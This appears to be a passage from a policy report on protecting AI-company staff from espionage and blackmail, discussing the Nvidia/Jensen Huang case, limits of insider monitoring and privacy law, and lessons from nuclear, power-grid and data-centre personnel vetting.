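In its amended S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, Anthropic also warned investors that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they join. Companies list many possible risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that anyone has done this. Anthropic did report that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there.

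The best-known measure is the staff briefing on sexual entrapment. According to The Korea Daily, OpenAI tells employees how Russian intelligence sent women with champagne to American diplomats' hotel rooms, then sent other women and men to see who would succeed. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report, describes advice from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, such as avoiding strangers at industry events and not drinking alone in hotel bars.

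Such advice can work. A woman approached a Google AI engineer at a New York gym, said she came from a small town near where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He thought something was wrong and reported her to Google's security team, which told him she was probably a spy. A member of that team estimated that suspected cases had nearly doubled in a year, though staff may be reporting more of them because they are better informed.

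But this engineer had nothing to hide. A briefing on how to avoid a trap is little help to someone who has already fallen into one by going to the lunch and then to the hotel. That person would need a leniency channel for reporting what happened.

According to IANS, some companies have also discussed not sending single male employees to conferences abroad. This would probably be illegal in California, which bans job discrimination based on sex or marital status. It would also exclude the wrong people, because a married employee usually has more to lose if an affair becomes public.

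### What monitoring can catch

Companies also search their computer records for signs of insider threats. Google's Facade system, for example, flags access to documents that does not fit a person's usual work. This could expose an engineer whom a blackmailer forces to open another team's files, but it is much less likely to expose one forced to copy files they use every day or to ignore an alert.

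Even large thefts can go unnoticed for a long time. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI infrastructure. Prosecutors said Ding began uploading the material to a personal account in May 2022. Google found the uploads only in December 2023, after learning that Ding had presented a start-up to investors in Beijing. Nobody has suggested that Ding was blackmailed, but a blackmailed engineer could have used the same method.

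False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, one of whom is acting under coercion, and each month its system flags 90% of coerced employees and 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag about 25 innocent people a month and probably the coerced one, so only about one in 29 people flagged would be a real case. In most months there would be no real case. Questioning all 25 about their marriages and debts would soon do more harm than good.

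Monitoring may be more useful for investigating a crime than for preventing it. At OpenAI, a routine physical search found the recording device in the executive conference room. *How OpenAI Used AI to Detect Insider Threats* (Cross, 2026) reports that prosecutors then used the accused engineer's searches on a workplace tool and a spouse's chatbot account as evidence. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged him with acting for a foreign government. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

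Companies should closely monitor what people do with model weights and safeguards rather than try to detect who seems worried. A system that searched staff messages for signs of debt or an unhappy marriage would collect the secrets a blackmailer wants. It would also discourage employees from asking colleagues for advice.

### The Nvidia case

Suppose the chief executive of a company that designs chips for training leading AI models told staff in a memo that he had been unfaithful to his wife. The board accepted his resignation three days later and announced it the next day in a company filing that gave no reason. Less than two weeks after that, it voted unanimously to reinstate him.

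The press identified the woman as Alice Huang, who is not related to him. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. Ma reports that US officials believe China's Ministry of State Security recruited her and that she passed information to Beijing.

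China calls the allegation unsubstantiated. U.S. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded whether she was a spy, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026). Xinhua, which the Chinese state owns, also reports that the FBI does not consider her a Chinese officer or asset.

Jensen Huang told House committee leaders on December 1 that he had not believed she was a spy and that the government had never given him a defensive briefing, an official warning that a foreign service may be targeting someone. When Nvidia announced his return, it said that information from senior government officials had made the board confident that the return posed no national security risk. Those officials were not neutral. President Trump had publicly called for Huang's return the day before, and Vice President Vance had offered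 to have officials reassure the board, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). A committee of independent directors is still investigating.

These reports describe a suspected effort to gather information and gain influence, and none alleges blackmail. The case still shows whom an executive has to tell about such a relationship and what those people could then do.

Nobody needs a security clearance to run Nvidia or to decide which customers get its chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly had one because Nvidia had worked with the government's laboratories on supercomputers. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reportedly Had a Q-Level Nuclear Security Clearance*, citing CNN, reports that the Energy Department gave him a Q clearance, which covers nuclear secrets, in 2019.

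Huang testified that he met Alice Huang in late 2023 and that their sexual relationship began in 2024 and continued through 2025. A Q clearance must be renewed every five years, so his renewal probably fell in 2024. He did not mention her on the form, and said his lawyers had advised him that it was filled out properly. If the relationship began after he signed, the form may have been accurate. But clearance holders must also report close relationships with foreigners between renewals. That rule does little if holders don't know about it, and according to Congressman Brian Mast, Huang told lawmakers that he knew essentially nothing about such requirements.

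Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the government revoked Huang's clearance when he left Nvidia and that Huang is "quite unlikely" to get it back, according to Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026). Losing the clearance keeps Huang away from nuclear secrets but takes away none of his powers at Nvidia. The Lowy Institute's *Jensen Huang's affair exposes Silicon Valley's national security power*, a commentary published three days after his admission, argues that those powers mattered most. It identifies the danger as China's chance to influence Nvidia's position on chip sales to China, rather than any classified document.

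### What a duty to disclose would have changed

Nvidia's code of conduct already required employees to tell the legal team about personal relationships that create a conflict of interest, and Huang may have broken this rule, according to The Straits Times' *Geopolitics take Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's affair to new level of scandal* (2026). A chief executive who follows such a rule has to disclose the relationship to people who work for him, and they would find it hard to give him orders afterwards.

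If Huang had told the government about the relationship, he might have added little to what it already suspected. The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that intelligence officials briefed President Trump about the relationship roughly a year before it became public. But coming forward would have given officials an easy opportunity to warn Huang.

Telling independent directors would probably have changed more. They could have kept Huang out of every decision about Megaspeed. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a government investigation into Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nothing in his reported testimony shows that the relationship affected the timing, but the question would not have come up if someone else had decided when to stop the sales. The directors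 could also have had the security team protect his devices. Lawmakers say Alice Huang had unmonitored access to his computer at least once.

Disclosing a secret to the board would only partly protect an executive in this position, because a blackmailer could still threaten to tell the executive's spouse, investors or the public. Nvidia was worth almost $4.3 trillion, and its shares fell by as much as 8.8% after Huang's admission. Directors who know such a secret have a strong financial reason to hide it, so a blackmailer could try threatening them too. A board that accepts disclosures should therefore decide immediately what it will say if the secret comes out.

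### What a company lacks

Clearance investigators can search police and intelligence records, and lying to them on the questionnaire is a federal crime. A company can order a commercial background check with the employee's consent and call former employers. It cannot search the CIA's files, and it can usually do no more than dismiss an employee who lies. In the Nvidia case, the information about Alice Huang that worried people most came from American surveillance, which no private investigator could have matched.

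A contractor's employee in a clearance dispute gets written reasons and can take the case to a judge and then an appeal board, but most American employees can be dismissed at any time for almost any reason. The main exception for vetting is that an employer must give someone a copy of a commercial background check before rejecting them because of it, so that they can correct mistakes. A company could create its own appeal panel, but employees would have to trust a panel that the company could abolish.

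Company files also have less legal protection than government files, because the federal Privacy Act limits how agencies can use and share personal records but does not cover private employers. Lawyers can demand a company's records in a lawsuit, including an employee's divorce case. If an engineer had told the company about an affair, the company might then have to disclose it to the engineer's spouse.

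### Questions a company may not ask

Laws in the places where AI companies operate also rule out some of the methods that clearance investigators use.

| Law | What a company may not do | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| US Employee Polygraph Protection Act | Ask for lie-detector tests in most private jobs | Ask a suspected employee to take one while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, under strict rules |
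| Americans with Disabilities Act | Ask about disabilities before offering a job, or ask current staff unless the question is job-related and necessary | Ask about gambling, debts and current illegal drug use |
| California's constitutional right to privacy | Intrude seriously on private life without a strong enough reason | Ask a narrow question with a clear security purpose |
| New York's off-duty conduct law | Dismiss people for legal political or recreational activities in their own time | Act on an activity that creates a material conflict with its trade secrets or business |
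| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Collect facts about health or sex life, except on narrow grounds | Ask whether a conflict of interest exists, without the details |

Losing the polygraph does not matter much. In 2003, the US National Research Council studied its use for security screening and calculated that if ten spies worked among 10,000 employees, a fairly accurate test set to catch eight of them would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Polygraphs help mainly because nervous people confess during the interview, and those are probably not the people who would keep a secret under pressure.

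American law does not count compulsive gambling as a disability, so a company can ask an engineer about gambling debts. The company usually cannot ask about treatment for depression, even though an intelligence officer might find that just as useful for blackmail. This restriction does little harm, because asking everyone about depression would mostly discourage staff from seeing doctors.

New York's law protecting off-duty recreation would do little for an employee dismissed over an affair, because courts there have mostly refused to treat romance as recreation. Employees cannot rely on the law to protect them if they disclose something compromising, so the company has to promise not to punish them for being honest.

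### Staff from other countries

Only American citizens can normally get security clearances, but AI companies recruit from all over the world. The research group MacroPolo found that, among leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many of those who studied in China have probably become American citizens since, but they may still have parents or siblings there.

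Under the clearance rules, such relatives can be a reason to refuse access. An AI company that applied the same standard would lose many of its best researchers and could face lawsuits for national-origin discrimination. It would also gain less than it might expect, because a two-person rule already limits what someone can achieve by threatening an employee's relatives.

Foreign staff also risk more by disclosing. An employee on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled workers, has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. The harm from reporting (L in the model) may include the loss of a home and a partner's job. A company that wants these employees to report should promise to keep them employed during any review and ask everyone in the same role the same questions.

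### When the employer holds the secret

An employer that collects compromising facts about its staff also gains leverage over them, even if it never threatens anyone. An engineer who has told the security team about an affair may later hesitate to tell a regulator about a skipped safety test, for fear that the company would reveal the affair.

AI companies have used other kinds of leverage on critics. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Some former employees kept quiet because of these terms. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them, and said it had never taken anyone's shares back.

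Enforcement of security rules can also be hard to distinguish from retaliation. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. Nothing suggests that the company used personal disclosures against them. In 2024, it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said he was dismissed partly because of a memo to the board about weak security, but OpenAI denied this. Outsiders cannot easily judge such disputes, and it would be even harder if the company could say that a confidential review had found the person unfit for access.

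The people most likely to suffer are often the ones a security team needs. Some OpenAI staff were raising concerns about its security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in 2022, five people told reporters for a story carried by AsiaOne. Such people will not admit anything if they believe it will end up in their personnel files.

A company can reduce this danger by keeping disclosures separate from personnel files, recording who opens the disclosures, and forbidding managers to see them. If it removes someone's access within a year of that person making a complaint, an outsider should review the decision. These rules help only while the company follows them, which is the main reason to consider storing disclosures outside the company.

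### Government clearances for a few roles

The US government could vet the people whose access is most dangerous. According to IANS, a June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed agencies to partner with willing AI companies to protect their technology, including by helping to vet personnel.

Government vetting would give companies checks they cannot run themselves, above all a check against intelligence records. It would also keep most of employees' secrets from their employer. When the government clears a contractor's employee, the company learns the outcome but not what neighbours told investigators. A company security officer may use the employee's questionnaire only to check for missing answers.

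However, the government grants clearances to people who need classified information, and a commercial model's weights are not classified, so Congress or the president would have to create a new kind of check for the people who guard them. Most foreign staff would be ineligible, and investigations take an average of 82 days, which is a long time in this industry. A government angry with an AI company could also delay or withdraw clearances to pressure it. The company could do little about that, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that outside reviewers generally may not second-guess a decision to refuse a clearance.

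Huang had a high clearance and officials reportedly suspected the relationship, but by his account nobody warned him. More clearances alone would not have fixed that. It would be more useful to clear one independent director and the head of security at each leading AI company, so that officials can tell them what they suspect about an executive. Only two or three people per company would need clearance, and the warning would reach someone who can act on it. Officials might still say nothing, either to protect a source or for political reasons.

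### An outside custodian

A company could instead pay an independent organisation to hear its employees' secrets and report only whether each person is fit for privileged access. American transport companies already use a similar arrangement for the drug tests they must give pilots and truck drivers. The laboratory sends the results to an independent doctor, who asks any worker who tests positive for an explanation. If the worker has a valid prescription, the doctor reports the test as negative and normally doesn't tell the employer about the medicine. However, the doctor must tell the employer if the medicine makes the worker dangerous.

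A custodian could interview all AI staff with privileged access once a year and tell the company only whether each person is fit, fit with conditions, or not fit. A condition might be that an engineer should not work on a certain customer's account. The custodian would keep brief notes and offer a second interviewer to anyone who disagreed with the result.

This would make it much harder for a company to misuse what staff disclose, but a blackmailer could still threaten to tell the employer. Suppose 60 of the engineer's 100 units of harm would come from the employer's reaction and 40 from the family's. If the custodian clears the engineer without telling the employer the secret, exposure would do as much harm as before, so H stays at 100 and the largest demand worth meeting stays at 50.

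The company therefore has to promise in advance that it will not punish anyone for a fact the custodian already knew and accepted. An engineer who believed this promise would fear only the family's 40 units, and the largest demand worth meeting would fall to 20 units. The custodian would also need to give employees a dated receipt for their disclosures, as NASA does for pilots.

The custodian would have other weaknesses. It would know mainly what employees chose to tell it. It would have to obey most of the same laws as the employer, since it would be asking questions on the employer's behalf. If several companies shared one custodian, its notes would be as tempting to a foreign intelligence service as the government clearance files that were stolen. It would also tend to reject too many people, because everyone would blame it for clearing a future thief but hardly anyone would notice if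 it wrongly rejected an honest engineer. Publishing how many people it rejects and how many win on appeal would help.

Colleagues in a small team would also guess why someone had lost access, unless the company regularly rotated its staff.

### Asking about pressure instead of private life

The least intrusive option is to ask engineers about pressure rather than their private lives. A company needs to know whether someone could use an engineer's access, so it could ask whether anyone has tried to pressure them, whether they can think of anyone who might, and whether they know whom to call. The engineer can answer yes without explaining why, and so without disclosing an affair, for example.

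These questions are easier to justify under privacy law, and staff with relatives abroad can answer them without naming anyone. Asking them every year would remind employees that the company expects such threats and won't be shocked by one.

They can fail because people often do not recognise the danger. Ma quotes Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, who said an executive may already be "emotionally invested and unwilling to listen" by the time anyone raises concerns. Huang has said he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy, so he could have truthfully answered that nobody was putting pressure on him.

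A company should therefore add a few factual questions. It could ask whether an employee has a close personal relationship with anyone who works for a customer, a supplier, a competitor or a foreign government. Most employees will never have anything to report, and answering takes no judgment about the other person's motives. The question should list examples, including affairs, so that nobody has to ask a lawyer whether a relationship counts. People can still lie, and someone hiding an affair from a spouse often will, but they can no longer say that they misunderstood the question.

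### Disclosure to the board

Executives need a different disclosure arrangement because almost everyone they could tell works for them. The natural person to tell is an independent director, advised by a lawyer who represents the board.

Directors can take a decision away from the chief executive, which a security officer cannot do. Nvidia has moved toward more board oversight since the scandal. Its board created a committee of independent directors for national security and export controls, and is looking for a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee. O'Neill also recommends giving other people a way to intervene when the boss won't listen, and a director is better placed to intervene than a bodyguard or an assistant.

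Executives may have more to gain from honesty than they think. Of the nearly 3,000 chief executives who left large American companies between January 2017 and October 2026, only 47 left amid allegations of misconduct, the Straits Times reports. Boards usually act because an executive broke company policy or hid an affair, not because of the infidelity itself. McDonald's dismissed Steve Easterbrook in 2019 over a relationship with an employee, and later recovered more than $100 million from him after accusing him of lying about other such relationships. These figures cannot show how boards treat executives who confess early, because successful confessions rarely become public.

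Directors are not always independent in practice. Many owe their seats to the chief executive, and at Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the whole board. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board reinstated Huang days after its chair said it did not intend to bring him back. The board may have had good reasons, but it was under heavy pressure from investors and the president, and a board in that position would struggle to restrict a popular founder.

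Boards can make disclosure easier by writing down its consequences before they know whom they will affect. For example, an executive who discloses a relationship with someone at a customer would automatically lose any say over that customer, and a second executive would have to approve related sales. The director who receives the disclosure could then apply the rule without having to judge the executive's private life.

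## Vetting at nuclear plants, power grids and data centres

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how to vet their staff. For decades, American nuclear plants have had to follow detailed federal rules that combine background checks, compulsory reporting and temporary removal from sensitive work. The rules for power grids are much less detailed, and most data centres do what their customers and certifiers require.

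Stopping blackmail was not the main purpose of any of these rules. Nuclear regulators aim to prevent sabotage and theft whatever the motive, so some of their rules help a blackmailed employee only incidentally.

### Getting into a nuclear plant

A civil nuclear plant must vet everyone who can enter its protected areas without an escort. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* also cover anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, including remotely. A network administrator who never visits the plant therefore needs the same approval as a reactor operator, as do the officials who decide whom to approve.

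The plant confirms the applicant's identity, questions past employers, and checks the applicant's credit history and criminal record. It also interviews people who know the applicant but are not close relatives. The applicant then takes a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone with worrying results and everyone in the most critical jobs.

After approval, all staff learn to recognise worrying behaviour in their colleagues, pass an exam on it, and must report what they see. Supervisors review each person every year. The plant repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for people such as reactor operators, armed guards and administrators of plant networks. Managers must renew the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days and remove anyone who no longer needs to go there.

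Plants must judge whether each person is trustworthy and reliable, but the rule does not list vulnerability to coercion as a separate concern. A reviewer who finds large debts can take them into account without considering who might exploit them. The review would probably uncover an affair only by chance. Trained colleagues might notice that a blackmailed operator had become anxious or short of money, but they would be much less likely to notice one who ignored a single alarm.

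### Reporting an arrest or a drinking problem

Nuclear plant staff must promptly report any arrest, criminal charge or conviction, apart from minor matters such as speeding tickets. An official must review the case on the day the report arrives, and may withdraw the person's access while looking into it. Other plants may not ask about that temporary withdrawal unless it is still in force or led to the person being refused access. Someone the plant clears can therefore change jobs without explaining the episode again.

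If one plant permanently refuses someone, that person cannot enter any other American nuclear plant, even with an escort, without first going through the full approval process again. This stops a dangerous person from moving to another plant, but it also makes honesty riskier for people being vetted.

Suppose a blackmailer wants an operator to overlook an alert. In the first example of the blackmail model, an operator who complies with such a demand loses 40 units on average. Suppose reporting the threat leads to a temporary removal in which the operator loses 20 units, with a 25% chance that the removal becomes permanent. If the operator could then find similar work elsewhere, permanent removal might mean losing another 40 units. The average loss from reporting would be 20 + 0.25 × 40 = 30 units, so the operator would report. If the whole industry turned the operator away, permanent removal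 might mean losing another 120 units. The average loss from reporting would then be 20 + 0.25 × 120 = 50 units, so the operator would comply.

Separate fitness-for-duty rules, in Part 26 of the same title of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover drugs, alcohol and fatigue. Plants test people before they start, after certain accidents, when there are grounds for suspicion, and at random. They must run an employee assistance programme that offers confidential counselling and referrals. Plants may not require the programme to routinely pass on the names of people who ask for help, but counsellors must warn the plant about anyone who is an immediate hazard, such as someone who has worked while drunk and is likely to do it again.

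Nuclear plants offer some limited leniency to people who seek treatment on their own initiative, who do not have to list that treatment when they apply for access. They must still list any illegal drug use or alcohol abuse, usually over the past five years. A blackmailer could still threaten to reveal the drug use itself. Once the plant knows about a problem, much the same review follows whether the employee disclosed it or someone else discovered it. American clearance adjudicators, by contrast, give credit for coming forward.

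An employee who fails a test for the first time can return to work after an expert finds them fit, if they follow a treatment plan and normally pass at least 15 tests over three years. Few employers outside the industry state the conditions for returning so clearly. Employees who know the conditions, even strict ones, have less to fear from exposure.

However, plants need not offer the assistance programme to contractors' employees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026), which regulates civil plants, reports that contractors' employees test positive two to three times as often as the plants' own. The people most likely to have this kind of secret may therefore have the least access to confidential help, unless their employer provides it.

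### The rules are loosening

In June 2026 the commission proposed relaxing many of these requirements, following an executive order to reduce the burden on the nuclear industry. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that nuclear plants should stop repeating credit checks on approved staff, because repeat checks add little and criminal record updates and observation by colleagues find problems more effectively. That may be true of sabotage in general, but gambling debts are not a crime and are hard for colleagues to notice. Officials who run security clearances now check financial records continuously, which is probably the better approach to blackmail risk.

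Supervisors who see an employee often would no longer have to complete an annual review, which would matter less because a form adds little to daily contact. The annual random testing rate would fall from 50% to 25% for most plant employees but stay at 50% for operators and security staff. Plants that joined an FBI service that automatically reports new arrests could repeat criminal record checks less often. This might well be an improvement, since an automatic notice arrives sooner than a check every few years and does not depend on the employee's honesty.

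The largest change would apply to plants that can show that sabotage could not cause a serious release of radiation, even if nobody intervened. They could drop psychological assessments and replace formal training in observation with brief advice on what to report. This reasoning is sound if the plant's engineering does prevent such a release, because a blackmailer gains little from an operator who cannot do much damage.

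The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) condemned the proposal as a way to save reactor owners money at the expense of security. The commission expects the whole package to save the industry roughly $50 million a year but says security would remain adequate.

In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission retired its separate inspection procedures for access authorization and fitness for duty, and moved the parts it considers most important into broader procedures, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). The commission reported that its inspectors carried out 162 security inspections in 2025, 10% fewer than the year before, and found 64 problems, down 48%. These figures cover all areas of security, including fences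 and guards as well as vetting. The drop in problems found could mean that plants had improved or that inspectors were detecting fewer of the problems that existed.

### Nuclear weapons and their materials

The Energy Department, which builds and maintains American nuclear warheads, has a stricter system called the Human Reliability Program. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it covers people who work with nuclear explosives, have access to large quantities of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or know the weak points in the protection of nuclear shipments.

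Managers can nominate other dangerous jobs for the programme, but they must first consider whether tighter controls would make this unnecessary. If such controls are practical, the department must adopt them instead. This order makes sense, because a company that uses software to stop engineers from copying model weights on their own has less reason to ask about their debts.

Everyone in the programme needs a Q clearance, which covers nuclear secrets. They also need a new certification every year, based on reviews by a supervisor, a medical team, a manager and security officials. Supervisors must report signs such as deceit, recurring money trouble or unusual stress. Members must report problems that might affect their own work and any they notice in other members. Some also undergo a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph test.

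The programme takes coercion into account mainly through the security clearance. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) apply Directive 4, which treats vulnerability to pressure as a security concern.

When a supervisor immediately removes someone from the programme's duties, that person must stop the work and cannot enter the areas that hold the material, even with an escort. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supervisory review* gives the supervisor 24 hours to tell the programme's managers. An evaluation follows, and a person who still meets the standard can return. Under the Code, removal is "not, in itself, cause for loss of pay", benefits or employment status.

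This separates the decision about whether someone should have access today from the decision about whether they should keep their job, which employers often treat as one. If managers have any doubt about certifying someone, they must decide against that person. The rule sounds harsh, but it is easier to accept when the person is still paid.

The protection is weaker for a blackmail victim than for someone removed for a medical reason. The programme's own managers and doctors can deal with a medical case. A security concern, which blackmail almost certainly would be, goes to the officials who decide on clearances. They may suspend or revoke the clearance, and someone whose job requires one can then lose the job. An employee who can foresee this will find a promise about the initial removal less reassuring.

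The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers the people who handle, guard or control nuclear weapons. A commander certifies each member, medical staff tell the commander about conditions that could affect reliability, and members must report their own problems. If a member is taking a strong painkiller or going through a family crisis, the commander can suspend them from nuclear duties and bring them back when the problem has passed. Permanent removal is a separate decision. Members also need security clearances, so Directive 4 applies to them.

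Temporary suspension lets people report a problem without ending their careers, but only if they see their colleagues return. Commanders could make this much more believable by regularly publishing how many suspended members came back and how long it took.

### Do people come forward?

The best public figures on removals cover 1975 to 1990, when the American military permanently removed about 3% to 5% of the members of its reliability programme each year, according to the physician Herbert Abrams. The reasons included alcohol, drugs, negligence and poor attitude, with no separate category for coercion. A member might reasonably have seen removal as a serious possibility. But these figures cover everyone in the programme, and people who reported their own problems may have been removed less or more often.

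At civil plants, drug tests give the clearest sign that people hide problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that 25% to 30% of drug-testing violations each year are attempts to cheat, usually with someone else's urine. It therefore wants to let plants use saliva tests, which a collector can watch from start to finish. Most workers never fail a test, but a large share of those with something to hide chose to risk a second offence rather than admit the first. Cheating on a test is still different from failing to report a threat.

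Pilots provide more direct evidence, since they can lose their permission to fly if they report a medical problem. In a 2022 survey of 3,765 American pilots by William Hoffman and colleagues, 56% said they had avoided health care because they feared losing that permission. Some had withheld information from a doctor or sought advice informally. Pilots with such worries may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower. Yet pilots report their flying mistakes in great numbers, probably because reporting a mistake can protect their licence, while reporting a medical problem puts it at risk.

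Observation by colleagues also has limits. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that airmen in the force that guarded missiles at a Wyoming base had used or sold LSD in 2015 and 2016. The Air Force disciplined 14 of them, and courts-martial convicted six. The colleagues best placed to notice the drug use were taking part in it. Nobody is known to have blackmailed them, but anyone who found out could have threatened several guards at once.

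Vetting can also fail completely. In August 2014, someone inside the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium drained the oil from a turbine, wrecking the turbine and shutting the reactor down for months. Investigators have never publicly identified the culprit, so it is not known whether coercion played a part. The plant's operator responded by adding cameras and requiring people to work in pairs in some areas, evidently because it concluded that better background checks would not be enough.

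### Power grids

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the main North American power grid, and in the United States a federal regulator approves them. One of these standards, CIP-004, sets rules for staff and contractors with electronic or unescorted physical access to important control systems.

Before granting someone access, a utility must carry out a personnel risk assessment, which involves confirming the person's identity and checking their criminal record for the past seven years. Each utility decides which offences matter. It must repeat the assessment at least every seven years.

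This assessment does not address coercion. Utilities do not have to look at debts, interview anyone, assess foreign ties or ask whether an employee is being pressured. A criminal record is also of little use to a blackmailer once the employer has seen it, and the check would not reveal a control-room operator's hidden gambling problem.

CIP-004 also does not require arrests to be reported. An operator arrested the week after a background check could keep working for almost seven years before the utility had to repeat the check. Many utilities have stricter policies, and operators of nuclear plants must also follow the nuclear rules. But a blackmailer can look for a utility that does only the minimum.

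The assessment covers large control centres and many major substations and power stations, but generally not the many smaller facilities that NERC classes as low impact. One small facility matters little, but a blackmailer who coerced someone with remote access to hundreds of them could do more harm than the classification suggests.

The standard's controls on access are stronger than its checks on people. Utilities must check every quarter that everyone with access is authorized to have it. When someone leaves or is dismissed, the utility must end their physical and remote access within 24 hours. These rules limit how long a coerced person is useful to a blackmailer, and they don't require the utility to know about anyone's private life.

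### Data centres and cloud administrators

No general American law appears to require a commercial data centre to vet its staff. Most requirements come from customers. A cloud company that sells to federal agencies normally has to screen employees before they get access to government systems, and screen some of them again later. Anyone who can read unencrypted police records stored by the company needs a fingerprint check. Staff who run classified systems need security clearances, which carry reporting duties. An administrator at the same company who serves ordinary customers may have had only a commercial background check.

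A 2024 European Union regulation goes somewhat further, requiring cloud and data-centre providers to check, as far as feasible, the backgrounds of employees whose roles make it necessary. National privacy and employment laws limit what providers can look for.

Many data centres also hold certificates that reassure customers. The international standard ISO 27001 calls for background checks before and after hiring, in proportion to the risk. For a SOC 2 report, another common form of assurance, an accountant examines whether a company's controls meet a set of general criteria. Both leave companies so much freedom that a company could earn either one without ever asking employees whether anyone has threatened them.

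A government contract does not guarantee good supervision. In 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands for them. The escorts had passed vetting, but some lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons, by contrast, requires each person to understand the task well enough to notice something wrong. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work within days of the report.

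The table compares the minimum rules in each sector. Individual employers may do more.

| Sector | Who must pass vetting | Is coercion considered? | Must staff report later events? | Does a self-report bring leniency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear plants | People with unescorted access or harmful electronic access | Not by name | Yes, including arrests and colleagues' worrying behaviour | Partly; help is confidential, and a temporary withdrawal usually stays private |
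| Nuclear weapons and materials | People who handle, guard or control them | Yes, through clearances | Yes, including their own and colleagues' problems | Partly; people can return after temporary removal, but doubt counts against them |
| Power grid | People with access to the more important control systems | No | No | No rule |
| Commercial data centres | Depends on the customer, certificate and country | Rarely, except for cleared staff | Mainly cleared staff | Usually up to the company |

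### What an AI data centre could copy

An AI data centre could adopt most of the best features of nuclear and grid vetting through its own policies and contracts. It could start by listing the jobs that allow serious damage, including remote ones, and remove as many dangerous powers from them as possible before vetting anyone. It could renew the remaining access every month, as nuclear plants do for their vital areas, and end it within 24 hours when someone leaves, as utilities do.

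Temporary removal is the most valuable feature to copy. Besides continuing to pay someone who reports a threat, the company could promise them a same-day review and leave the episode out of later references. It should go further than the Energy Department and promise another job at the same pay if the person cannot safely return. A large AI company can usually find such a job, but a small contractor that supplies three technicians may not be able to. The data centre's owner would therefore have to pay for this promise in its contracts.

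The company could also pay for confidential counselling and publish the few situations in which a counsellor must alert the company. Contractors should have the same access as employees, because guards, cleaners and cooling engineers often work for other firms. Someone in debt could then get help before a blackmailer finds out about the debt.

Observation by colleagues needs more care. Unusual stress is a warning sign in the Energy Department's programme, but many people at an AI company would show it in the week before a release. If employees reported each other's moods, people would soon start hiding them. Training should concentrate on conduct, such as borrowing a colleague's login or asking for access without a clear reason.

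Other employers could require staff to report arrests, but the duty would be narrower than at a nuclear plant. California, for example, generally forbids employers to ask about arrests that did not lead to a conviction, though they may ask about a case still awaiting trial.

Other features depend on the government. Private employers generally cannot search the FBI's fingerprint records, or subscribe to its notices of new arrests, unless a law authorises it. Routine psychological tests of existing staff would be hard to justify under American disability law without a federal rule like the one for nuclear plants. A company has more freedom to test recruits after offering them a job, if it tests everyone entering the same role.

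AI companies would also need legal backing to share the names of people they had refused access, because a rejected engineer could sue them. Even with that backing, they should hesitate, because although a shared list would stop a thief from moving to a competitor, it could also discourage a blackmailed engineer from reporting the threat, as the nuclear example shows. If a government required such a list, the list should leave out people who lost access after reporting a threat themselves.

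Only a regulator can make every company meet the same minimum and send inspectors to check. Without one, an engineer who dislikes vetting questions can move to a competitor that asks none, and companies will be reluctant to be the first to ask them. Even a required minimum can be too low. A power utility can comply fully with CIP-004, the grid's standard for personnel security, and know nothing about the pressure on its operators.
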